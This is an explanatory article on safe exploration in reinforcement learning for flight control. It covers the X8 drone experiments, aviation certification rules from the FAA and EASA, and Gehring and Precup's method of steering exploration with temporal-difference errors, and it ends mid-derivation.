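# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for certified flight control

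## What does exploration mean for a flight controller that learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. This is useful for flight control because the designer does not need an exact mathematical model of the aircraft, which is hard to get for flight near the stall, in strong wind or with a damaged wing. But the controller must explore, which means taking some actions to learn their effects rather than because they currently look best. In an aircraft, one such action can be fatal. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to learn without such accidents. Certification, in which an aviation authority approves a design before it enters service, also requires the designer to show in advance how the controller will behave.

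### A controller that holds pitch

Pitch attitude is the angle of an aircraft's nose above or below the horizon, and holding it is one of the lowest-level tasks in flight control. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to hold pitch on the Skywalker X8, a 3.8 kg drone with a propeller and two elevons. Elevons are hinged surfaces on the wings that pitch the aircraft when they move together and roll it when they move in opposite directions. The controller also handled roll, but pitch alone is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

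The state is the information the controller has at each step. On the X8 it consists of fourteen quantities, including the rates of rotation, the airspeed, the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), the pitch error and the controller's own previous commands. The controller receives the ten most recent sets of these values, because a single set does not show turbulence or how this particular aircraft is responding. An action is a pair of elevon deflections, up to 30° either way, and the controller chooses a new action 50 times a second.

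The reward is the score for each step. Bøhn and colleagues gave half a point whenever the nose was within 3° of its target, a further sixth of a point when it was pitching slower than 4.3° a second, and nothing otherwise. Designers have considerable freedom in choosing the reward, and their choice affects how the vehicle flies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) subtracts a penalty for using thrusters and flaps from the reward for good attitude, so that the vehicle does not hold its attitude however much it has to use them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), the controller stopped the aircraft's rotation, but its commands to the control surfaces chattered because the reward included no penalty for changing them quickly.

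The policy is the rule by which the controller chooses an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more total reward. To do this, the learner uses a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action taken in a state. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. At 50 steps a second and a γ of 0.99, a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its value, one five seconds away about 8%, and one ten seconds away less than 1%, so a stall that an action causes ten seconds later would hardly change the estimated value of that action.

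The learner improves its value function by comparing each estimate with what happens next. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state before the step, r is the reward, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. For example, a simpler reward than the X8's could be +1 for each step with the nose inside the 3° band and −1 for each step outside it, with no discount. Before the step, the estimate is 10. A gust pushes the nose out of the band, so the reward is −1, and the estimate from the new state is 8. The TD error is −1 + 8 − 10 = −3. The result was three points worse than the old estimate implied, so the learner lowers that estimate by part of the error. With a step size of 0.1, it falls from 10 to 9.7.

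The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* points out that the temporal-difference error depends on the next reward and the next state, so it is available only one step later and cannot be used to block the action that produced it. A learner can only use past errors to judge which actions tend to have predictable results. Gehring and Precup based their measure of controllability on this idea.

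### Random actions, and actions chosen for a bonus

A controller that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one. But too much experimenting slows learning and can result in a poor policy, as *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. For a controller with a short list of possible actions, the simplest compromise is ε-greedy exploration, which means acting at random with some small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimated value. For elevon deflections, which form a continuous range, the usual method is to add noise to the policy's output. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a = π(s) + ξ, where π(s) is the action the policy would have chosen and ξ is a random number from a bell curve.

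Even a small probability of acting randomly adds up quickly at flight-control speeds. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour. If 5% of them are random, the aircraft performs 9,000 random actions an hour, or one every 0.4 seconds on average. Most would do no harm, since each lasts a fiftieth of a second and the next command can usually correct it. But if, for illustration, one random action in a million put the aircraft in an unrecoverable state, one aircraft would be lost about every 110 hours of flying on average.

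The learner may also gain little from such brief disturbances. The quadcopter paper describes uncorrelated noise as less suitable for control than noise from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which drifts smoothly instead of jumping at every step. Drifting noise holds a surface to one side for long enough to move the aircraft into states the learner would not otherwise reach, but this also takes the aircraft further from the states the learner can handle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential survey of how learning systems go wrong, makes the general point that exploration that follows one coherent plan over a long stretch may be more dangerous than isolated random actions.

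Guided exploration adds a bonus to the reward for states or actions the learner has rarely tried, rather than relying on chance. The bonus shrinks as those states and actions become familiar. Some methods get a similar effect by assuming that anything untried is good until experience shows otherwise. Guided exploration is far more efficient than random noise and works well in video games, but it takes no account of safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that a game-playing agent driven by novelty avoids dying only because restarting the level offers it nothing new. A pitch controller with the same bonus would favour steep dives and very high angles of attack, which are rare in its experience because sensible flying avoids them.

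A milder bonus rewards the policy for varying its actions, whatever the state. Bøhn and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a learning method that adds a term for the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its actions are spread. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) describes an entropy term in another popular method, proximal policy optimization. The term keeps the controller from settling too early on one way of flying, but it doesn't account for danger either.

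### Why flight is unforgiving

In most learning problems, reward accumulates, so a long run of good actions makes up for a brief mistake. In flight, a single bad action can lose the aircraft after many thousands of good ones, and no later action can recover it. An algorithm that maximises average reward can rate a policy highly even though it contains a rare fatal error, because the error hardly changes the average.

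A real aircraft also can't be reset after a failure. In the X8 simulator, each training episode lasted 18 seconds and began in a random condition, with up to 40° of bank and 15° of pitch, and the elevons anywhere in their range. Some of these starts could make the aircraft unstable before the controller had done anything. This was deliberate, because the controller then had to learn to recover. When it failed, the next episode began. The recovery controller with the chattering commands trained over 6,000 episodes, and losing control of a real aircraft that many times would be too dangerous.

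An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which it stays controllable and intact. For a pitch controller, the nearest edge is often the stall, where the angle of attack grows so large that the wing loses lift. Exploration is least risky in the middle of the envelope, where ordinary autopilots already do well. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019) motivated their simulator study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, by arguing that drone autopilots work in a much narrower envelope than experienced human pilots do. In that study, which preceded the X8 flights, their learned controller settled the simulated aircraft from more starting conditions than a conventional controller did. The best reason to use a learned controller is therefore better control away from the middle of the envelope,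 which is also a reason to explore there, where mistakes are most dangerous.

### What the controller cannot predict

An action's result can be unpredictable for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty is unpredictability that remains however much data the learner gathers. Gusts are the standard aircraft example. A controller may learn how strong they tend to be at a given wind speed but never be able to predict when the next one will arrive. How much uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the aircraft measures. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty calibration, explains that adding a new measurement to the inputs can make part of the apparent noise predictable. For example, a sensor that detected gusts ahead of the wing would help the controller predict when they will arrive.

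Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. When Bøhn and colleagues compared their simulation model with measurements from the real X8, the two differed markedly, most of all in the pitching moment, the turning force that raises or lowers the nose. The real aircraft had a definite pitching moment, but the engineers did not know it well enough, and they could learn more about it from further flights.

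Whether more data reduces a learner's uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails, and the result decides what happens in region B but has no effect in region A. A learner that collects data only in region A is exactly as uncertain about region B after a million samples as after none, while a single sample from region B would remove the uncertainty. If a small share of the data comes from region B, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. Similarly, a thousand hours of flying in warm air might leave a flight controller about as uncertain as before about the aircraft's pitch response with ice on the tail. Exploration helps because it changes where the data come from, but in an aircraft the missing data often lie where flying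 is most dangerous.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the learner trained on and those it now meets. The X8, for example, suffered structural damage between two sets of test flights, while the learned controller was not flying it, and the team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape. The damage and repair changed the elevon position needed for level flight. The controller coped, but such cases are worrying because, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns, a machine-learning system can perform badly when conditions change while appearing to perform well.

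### Simulator, test aircraft, aircraft in service

How much this matters depends on where the controller explores. A crash in a simulator uses up only a little computing time. Bøhn and colleagues began in simulation with 5,000 random actions, equivalent to 100 seconds of flight, and then needed only about three minutes of simulated experience to produce a controller fit to fly. But a controller can't learn in simulation about effects that the simulator's builders left out or got wrong. On the first real flights, the X8 oscillated so badly, mostly in pitch, that the team had to halve the controller's outputs to keep it in the air. This oscillation had not appeared in simulation. Cutting the simulator's pitch damping to a tenth of its original value helped somewhat, and training with a much longer delay between command and elevon movement removed nearly all of the remaining oscillation.

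Mistakes on a test aircraft have real consequences, but people can plan for them by flying high enough over an empty area with a pilot ready to intervene. The X8 team's pilot could take control at any moment with a switch, and flew every take-off and landing. The team set the exploration noise to zero for these flights, so the controller used the policy it had learned in simulation without exploring. They suggested that a method needing so little data might one day learn entirely on the real aircraft, given measures to make exploration safe, and that recordings of a human pilot could then replace the initial random actions.

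A controller that explores on an aircraft in service would experiment during routine flights, perhaps with passengers aboard, in weather and states of wear that no test plan included. It would gain the most relevant data and adapt to changes as they occurred. But this would conflict with the expectation that an approved policy is frozen, meaning that it does not change once installed.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

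Training produces a long series of policies, each a slight revision of the last. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, divides safe reinforcement learning methods into those that aim for a safy policy at the end of the series and those that require every policy along the way to be safe. Methods of the first kind can use penalties and let the learner make unsafe choices during training, which makes learning efficient, while the second kind have to restrict what the learner may try.

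For most of the field's history, researchers cared mainly about the final policy that training produced. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that this is adequate where an accurate simulator exists but inadequate for the many real systems that lack one. The reason, according to Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), is that a learner that gathers its own data has to let half-trained policies control the machine. They therefore set out to limit the probability of catastrophic failure at every round of training.

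Neither kind of safety guarantees the other. The X8's early policies may have crashed repeatedly in simulation, but those crashes have no bearing on whether the final policy is fit to fly. Conversely, a learner restricted to gentle manoeuvres might complete training without incident, yet end with a policy that handles a steep dive badly because it never encountered one in training. A controller that explores only in a simulator needs a safe final policy and evidence that the policy will also be safe on the real aircraft. A controller that explores in the air must also be safe at every step of training.

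Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) argue in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that a learner exploring on a real machine must consider whether it can recover from an action before trying it. Their example is a self-driving car, which random actions would almost certainly crash. They also argue that safe learning is impossible in general without further assumptions, because if the smallest change in policy could produce completely different behaviour, the learner could not use what it learned in one state to predict the next. They therefore assume that the machine responds smoothly, that a statistical model can give reliable bounds on its own errors, and that the designer can supply a starting policy that is safe in at least a small region. Smoothness is a fair assumption for an aircraft in cruise, but it is much harder to rely on close to the stall,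 where a slight increase in angle of attack can take away much of the lift.

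## What do certification rules allow a learned flight controller to do?

Aircraft designs need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Neither authority yet has rules in force specific to machine learning, so a learned controller has to meet the same safety requirements as any other system. Proving that it does is difficult because the accepted methods of proof are meant for software that people designed and can fully explain.

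### How severity sets the standard

For large passenger aircraft, the main US rule on systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. It requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The rule describes how rare in phrases such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) attaches numbers to them. This document is an advisory circular, so manufacturers may propose other ways to comply. EASA's equivalent guidance uses the same probability classes.

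| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
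| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

Each probability is an average over the working life of every aircraft of the type. Manufacturers don't have to calculate one for minor failures, because the FAA considers ordinary industry practice good enough.

The assurance level is the rigour that developers must apply to an item of software or electronic hardware. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a statement of plans from July 2024, matches the five levels to the five classes of severity. Software needs a level because it fails through mistakes in its requirements, design or code, rather than by wearing out at a rate that engineers can measure, as a pump does. Regulators therefore look at how thoroughly the developers searched for mistakes.

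The level depends on what the software controls and on the kind of aircraft. A learned pitch controller with full authority over an airliner's elevators could dive the aircraft into the ground, which would be catastrophic, so it would need level A. If it only suggested a pitch to the pilot, a lower level might be enough. For small drones, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. A controller like the one on the X8 might therefore need level D on a drone and level A on an airliner.

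Engineers apply these levels through four industry standards. ARP4761A describes safety assessment methods such as fault trees, which trace an aircraft failure back to its possible causes. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how requirements pass down from the whole aircraft to its parts. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. For the airliner's pitch controller, engineers would use ARP4761A to identify an unwanted dive as a catastrophic failure. Under ARP4754B, they would assign level A to the controller and write its requirements. The software team would then follow DO-178C at level A, and the processor team would follow DO-254. The FAA accepts these standards as ways to comply but does not require them.

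### The one-in-a-billion figure

The FAA's text sets the limit for catastrophic failures "on the order of" 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is often quoted as one in a billion flight hours. A calculated value up to three times higher can still qualify. The limit applies separately to each failure condition, such as an unwanted dive or the loss of all pitch control, rather than to the aircraft as a whole.

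The FAA traces the figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million hours. It later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion flight hours for each.

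Besides meeting the numerical requirement, the manufacturer must show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers usually do this by duplicating equipment, but duplication only partly protects a learned controller. If three computers run the same policy, the aircraft can survive a broken computer, but all three will choose the same bad action when the policy is wrong.

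The number also shows why testing alone cannot prove a controller safe. Suppose that catastrophic failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, a team must fly for so long that a controller failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

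e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

The team would need about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly those hours, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion. For less severe failures, the same calculation gives 30 million hours for the hazardous class and 300,000 for the major class. A fleet of 100 aircraft could fly the 300,000 hours in about four months.

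These hours count only for the controller that flew them, so if the policy changes during the test, the earlier hours don't count for the new policy. Simulated hours would count only to the extent that the simulator matched the real aircraft, and the X8's simulator at first did not.

A controller that explored in service would face an even stricter limit on each action. At 9,000 random actions an hour, the rate in the earlier example of a controller that acts randomly 5% of the time, the hourly allowance has to cover all 9,000:

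10⁻⁹ ÷ 9,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹³

Each random action can therefore have at most about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being catastrophic, and that assumes nothing else could cause the same failure. In the earlier illustration, one random action in a million was unrecoverable, which is about 9 million times the limit. Exploring less often raises the limit only in proportion. If the controller acted randomly 0.05% of the time, the limit would still be about 1 in 90 billion for each random action.

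Both calculations use the figure outside its usual purpose, since the FAA intends it for hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as broken parts, and does not ask for a failure probability for software. But random exploration resembles a part that fails at a known rate, because the designer sets how often the controller explores. No practical amount of flying could show that each random action was safe enough, so the designer would need another reason to believe the aircraft could survive a bad one, such as run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a trusted backup controller in time.

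### What the software standards cannot check

The FAA accepts that nobody can test every possible state of a complex system. Developers instead use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. DO-178C applies this process to software, and learned networks undermine two of its main checks.

In requirements tracing, engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, derive more detailed requirements for each system and item, and then write code that meets them. At every stage they can explain why a lower requirement satisfies the one above it. The FAA describes how learning breaks this chain. Suppose a pitch controller must keep the nose within 3° of its target. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines that calculate the pitch error and turn it into an elevator command. In a network with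 thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no particular weight implements the 3° requirement. The weights are the most detailed description of what the controller does, but engineers didn't derive them from the requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Conventional code might contain an instruction to push the nose down if the angle of attack exceeds 14°. If no test goes above 14°, that instruction never runs, and the coverage measurement reveals the gap. A neural network instead passes every input through the same multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron takes part to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A test in level cruise would therefore reach 100% even if the network commanded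 full nose-up at 15° of angle of attack.

The problem extends to safety assessment. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the effect on the aircraft. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), by an SAE International industry committee, had already concluded that the traditional methods were not enough on their own.

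EASA proposes learning assurance, which it defines as planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must perform as required, cope with disturbances, and generalise to data not used in training. Developers would have to show that their data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, and test the trained model on separate data. They would also have to show that the model's behaviour does not change when they move it from the training computer to the aircraft's computer.

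Testing a network on held-out examples is easiest in supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer and developers can count how often the trained network gets it right. Reinforcement learning provides a reward instead. A pitch controller's reward shows how well a flight went, but usually nobody knows the best elevator deflection for each moment. The data also depend on the policy, because its actions determine which states the aircraft visits. A test set that represents one policy's flights well may therefore become unrepresentative when the policy changes.

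According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the industry's draft standard concentrates on the development process. The agency expects applicants to also set and meet requirements for the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for. Developers can follow a careful process and still produce a network with a dangerous flaw, but tests of the finished network can also miss the flaw if they leave out the conditions that expose it.

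The FAA is also studying an alternative in which developers would argue for three general properties: intent (they have specified the right behaviour), correctness (the system meets the specification) and innocuity (anything else the system does is harmless). The FAA regards innocuity as the hardest to establish for AI. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, develop a method along these lines for machine-learning systems.

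### Learned systems and learning systems

The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay the same in operation, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Developers train and assess a learned system, then install the version they assessed. They may record data in service and use it to train an improved version, but they must assess that version before releasing it. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, although developers will need new methods to show compliance.

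Nobody can assess each version of a learning system before it flies. The safety case would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA is concerned that a system could learn something that is inaccurate or does not generalise, and become less safe than when the authority approved it. For example, a pitch controller might learn to respond more gently during a month of smooth air and then respond too slowly in turbulence.

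The FAA has given learning systems a lower priority than learned ones. In 2024 it thought that the authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years.

EASA's guidance leads to a similar result. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, EASA separates training, which takes place on the ground, from inference, the use of the trained model in operation. It concentrates on a fixed model whose exact version the developer can identify. The developer must work out which parts of the assessment to repeat even if only the computer that runs the model changes.

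### One project at a time

The FAA has chosen to gain experience from individual projects before writing general rules. A company that wants to use machine learning discusses it with the FAA early, and they settle the new questions in an issue paper, which records how that project will show compliance. The FAA encourages companies to start with functions that matter less for safety.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, took this route with a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins used a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins described the network's design, intended operating conditions, data collection, training and test results to the FAA. The network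 did not get a lower assurance level for being part of a larger system.

The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could meet the requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that new kinds of algorithm can be certified under existing processes. But this approval covers the method of showing compliance, and they do not report that the FAA approved the finished product.

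The case also differs greatly from flight control. The cruise-level network replaced an algorithm that already produced answers, so its developers could compare the two. A policy that does better than existing autopilots at the edge of the flight envelope has no established algorithm to be compared with there. A pilot can also ignore the network if it suggests a poor altitude, but a pitch controller acts 50 times a second, too fast for a pilot to consider each command before it takes effect.

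### Which functions a network may perform

EASA has published more general guidance than the FAA. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only where the machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data that isn't labeled with correct answers, only at level D. It left reinforcement learning to a later edition. EASA attributes the limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet its most demanding objectives, and it intends to revisit the limits.

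EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. At AI level 1, it assists a person, who makes the decisions. At AI level 2, it can act automatically under the oversight of a person who can override it. At AI level 3, it has full authority, with remote monitoring or none. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A learned autopilot supervised by a pilot might fit AI level 2 and still need assurance level A, because the pilot might have no time to correct a bad command near the ground. The 2024 guidance covers AI levels 1 and 2, but the limit on assurance levels would still exclude such an autopilot.

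The industry's draft standard has similar limits. A committee of engineers, regulators and academics is writing it through SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. SAE numbers it ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, explains that the first edition covers only supervised learning that takes place before installation, up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment gives a higher level. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second edition.

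An airliner's pitch controller trained by exploration would probably need level A, which is above what EASA and the draft standard will cover at first. A less critical controller, such as a drone's, might need only level D, but it would still fall outside the initial guidance because it uses reinforcement learning.

### What is in force in late 2026

EASA is developing binding rules for AI under RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's general AI law (EASA, 2026). According to EASA's announcement (republished by the trade event Avionics and Testing Innovations as *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at AI levels 1 and 2, with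 reinforcement learning to follow.

The proposal is not yet a rule. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to the aviation news outlet AVweb. EASA also plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third edition of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning.

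The joint standard, ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and that August they aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group is also preparing a report, with a target of June 2027, on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning. After publication, the FAA and EASA would each still have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted way to comply.

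Whether an authority has already approved a machine-learning system depends partly on how the term is defined. The FAA counts ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, as an existing use of AI because its standards use risk models produced by machine learning. There is less public evidence of approved neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA listed its guidance, proposals and research on AI but mentioned no approval, so it is unclear whether the expected approvals happened. Neither source describes an approved flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

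### Exploration before approval

Under these positions, a controller can explore only during development, either in a simulator or on a test aircraft under the separate permissions that govern experimental flying. The FAA recommends experimental aircraft and small drones for gaining experience, because society accepts more risk there than on scheduled passenger flights. After development, the developers choose one policy and submit it for approval, and the aircraft carries that policy unchanged.

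This restriction comes from guidance and plans, not from a law that bans learning in flight. An applicant could propose a controller that learns in service, but there is no accepted method for showing that such a controller is safe. The FAA has put off work on such a method, while EASA and the standards committee have started with models that do not change.

Freezing the policy fixes its weights but does not by itself stop exploration, because the network can still add random noise to its commands. The FAA describes learned systems as both fixed and deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same action. To fit this description, the developers would also have to turn off the noise, as the X8 team did for its flights. A frozen policy can still respond to changes in the aircraft if, like the X8's, it receives recent measurements as well as current ones.

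An airline could record flights under the frozen policy and send the data to the developers, who could train a new version and submit it for assessment. The cost of each assessment would limit how often they could do this. The recordings would contain only the actions that the frozen policy chose, the kind of gap that Young's hidden coin illustrates. To learn about untried actions, the developers would have to return to simulation or test flying and decide which ones were predictable enough to try.

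## How can temporal-difference error steer learning towards predictable actions?

A learner can remember which actions have produced large TD errors and choose them less often. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013) presents a simple way to do this. The learner keeps a running average of the absolute TD error for each action in each state. When choosing what to do, it subtracts a multiple of that average from each action's estimated value. Gehring and Precup tested the method only in simulation, on two small problems and a helicopter.

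### A running score for each action

The method needs a value for each action rather than for each state, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. Gehring and Precup learn Q with Sarsa, a standard method that compares the estimate for one action with the estimate for the next action the policy chooses:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Once the estimates are accurate, positive and negative errors cancel, so the average of δ is zero for predictable and unpredictable actions alike. The average size of the errors does not cancel. Gehring and Precup therefore define the controllability of an action, under a fixed policy, as the negative of its expected absolute TD error:

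C(s, a) = −E[|δ|]

A score of 0 means the result always matches the estimate, and a score of −5 means it is off by five points on average. In control theory, controllability instead means the available inputs can bring a system to any desired state. An aircraft could be controllable in this sense and still score badly in gusty air.

After each step, the learner moves the score a little towards the latest error:

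C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a))

Suppose the score is −4, the latest TD error is 6 or −6, and the step size α′ is 0.01. The bracketed term is 6 − 4 = 2, so the score falls by 0.02 to −4.02. An error of 1 would have raised the score to −3.97.

The step size α′ is smaller than α, the step size for Q, and was a tenth as large in the grid and helicopter experiments. Early in training, many errors come from poor value estimates rather than from the environment, and the smaller step size gives those estimates time to settle. It also makes the score slow to react if the aircraft later changes.

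The learner then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a)

where ω sets the weight of predictability. With ω at 0.5, an action worth 10 points with a score of −4 comes to 8, while an action worth 9 points with a score of −1 comes to 8.5, so the learner takes the second. Exploration bonuses often have the same form but the opposite effect. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds a bonus that is larger for actions whose values are more uncertain.

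The score affects only the choice of action. The learner still updates Q from the real rewards, so a designer who later wants bolder behaviour can lower ω without first removing a penalty from the value estimates. Gehring and Precup contrast this with methods that optimise the mean and variance of the reward together, which need more computation and don't keep a separate value function.

In the experiments, the learner also acted at random 10% of the time in the grid task and 5% of the time in the helicopter task. The score has no effect on these actions, so on an aircraft the designer would need to remove them or protect against them in another way.

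The learner has already calculated δ, so updating a table of scores adds only a small, fixed amount of computation per step. When there are too many states for a table, the learner describes each state by a list of features and estimates Q as a weighted sum of them. C then needs a second set of weights of the same size, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of features. For methods that build a model of the environment, it can grow with the square of that number, which is about 21 million for the 4,608 features in the helicopter task.

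Gehring and Precup chose the absolute error over the more usual variance because a few extreme values can dominate an estimate of variance, and TD errors are noisy while the policy and values are still changing. For safety, though, the extreme values may be the important ones. For example, one action's error might always be +1 or −1, while another's is about +0.5 nearly every time but −500 once in a thousand tries. Both have an average absolute error of about 1, so they get the same score, even though their average squared errors are 1 and about 250.

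### What the convergence result covers

Gehring and Precup state that, for a fixed policy, Q and C both converge, even when the learner estimates them from features. They base this on an existing theorem about linked updates that run at different speeds, and they omit the detailed proof.

An exploring learner's policy changes as Q and C change. To guarantee that such a learner reaches the best policy, the authors expect that the policy would also have to change slowly and smoothly compared with the estimates, and that the influence of C would have to shrink over time. They considered such a scheme impractical and did not pursue it. The convergence result therefore applies better to a fixed policy than to the learning process the method is meant to guide.

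Even for a fixed policy, convergence concerns long-run averages and does not limit the number of crashes before the estimates settle or the chance that the next action is fatal. Gehring and Precup also left the question of how much experience the method needs to future work. A certification case based on a limit such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would need a kind of bound that this method does not provide.

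### The slippery grid

The first experiment used a grid of 18 by 18 cells. The agent started in a random cell and could move up, down, left or right, and its moves always worked. The agent lost one point for each ordinary step and ten for each attempt to leave the grid. An episode ended when the agent reached a fixed goal or had taken 150 steps.

Several rectangular patches of the grid were "slippery". A step out of a slippery cell earned a random reward, spread evenly between −12 and 10. The average of that range is (−12 + 10) ÷ 2 = −1, the same as for an ordinary step. A learner that cares only about average reward therefore has no reason to go around a patch, and the only difference is the spread. For an evenly spread reward, the average distance from the mean is a quarter of the width of the range:

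(10 − (−12)) ÷ 4 = 5.5

Once the values have settled, and ignoring the agent's own random moves, an ordinary step has a TD error and a score of 0. A step out of a slippery cell scores −5.5. With ω at 0.5, this becomes a penalty of 2.75 points, nearly as much as the agent loses over three ordinary steps.

If the score starts at zero, an untried action looks perfectly predictable. With α′ = 0.01, the score then takes about 69 tries of the same action in the same cell to reach half of its final value. That many tries do no harm in a grid, but an aircraft might not survive 69 tries of a dangerous action.

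Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each. A map of the learned scores showed the patches correctly. The agent learned faster and its total reward varied less than with plain Sarsa. Intermediate values of ω gave the most stable value estimates at the end of training, and the best ω hardly depended on the step size.

### Where the warning arises

These results are somewhat surprising, because the score penalises steps out of slippery cells, while the agent needs a warning before it steps in. Inside a patch, every ordinary move carries the same penalty of 2.75 points, so the penalty doesn't change which of these moves is best.

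The step into a patch has a fixed reward of −1, so it would have no TD error and no penalty if the value estimates inside the patch were exact and steady. The one-step score can discourage entering only because those estimates keep changing. Each random reward pushes the value of the slippery cell up or down, so the next time the agent steps in, the value differs slightly from the one it predicted.

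The size of this effect depends on the step size α. The random reward has a standard deviation of 22 ÷ √12 ≈ 6.35. If the learner keeps updating the value of a single slippery cell at a constant step size, the estimate ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of

6.35 × √(α ÷ (2 − α))

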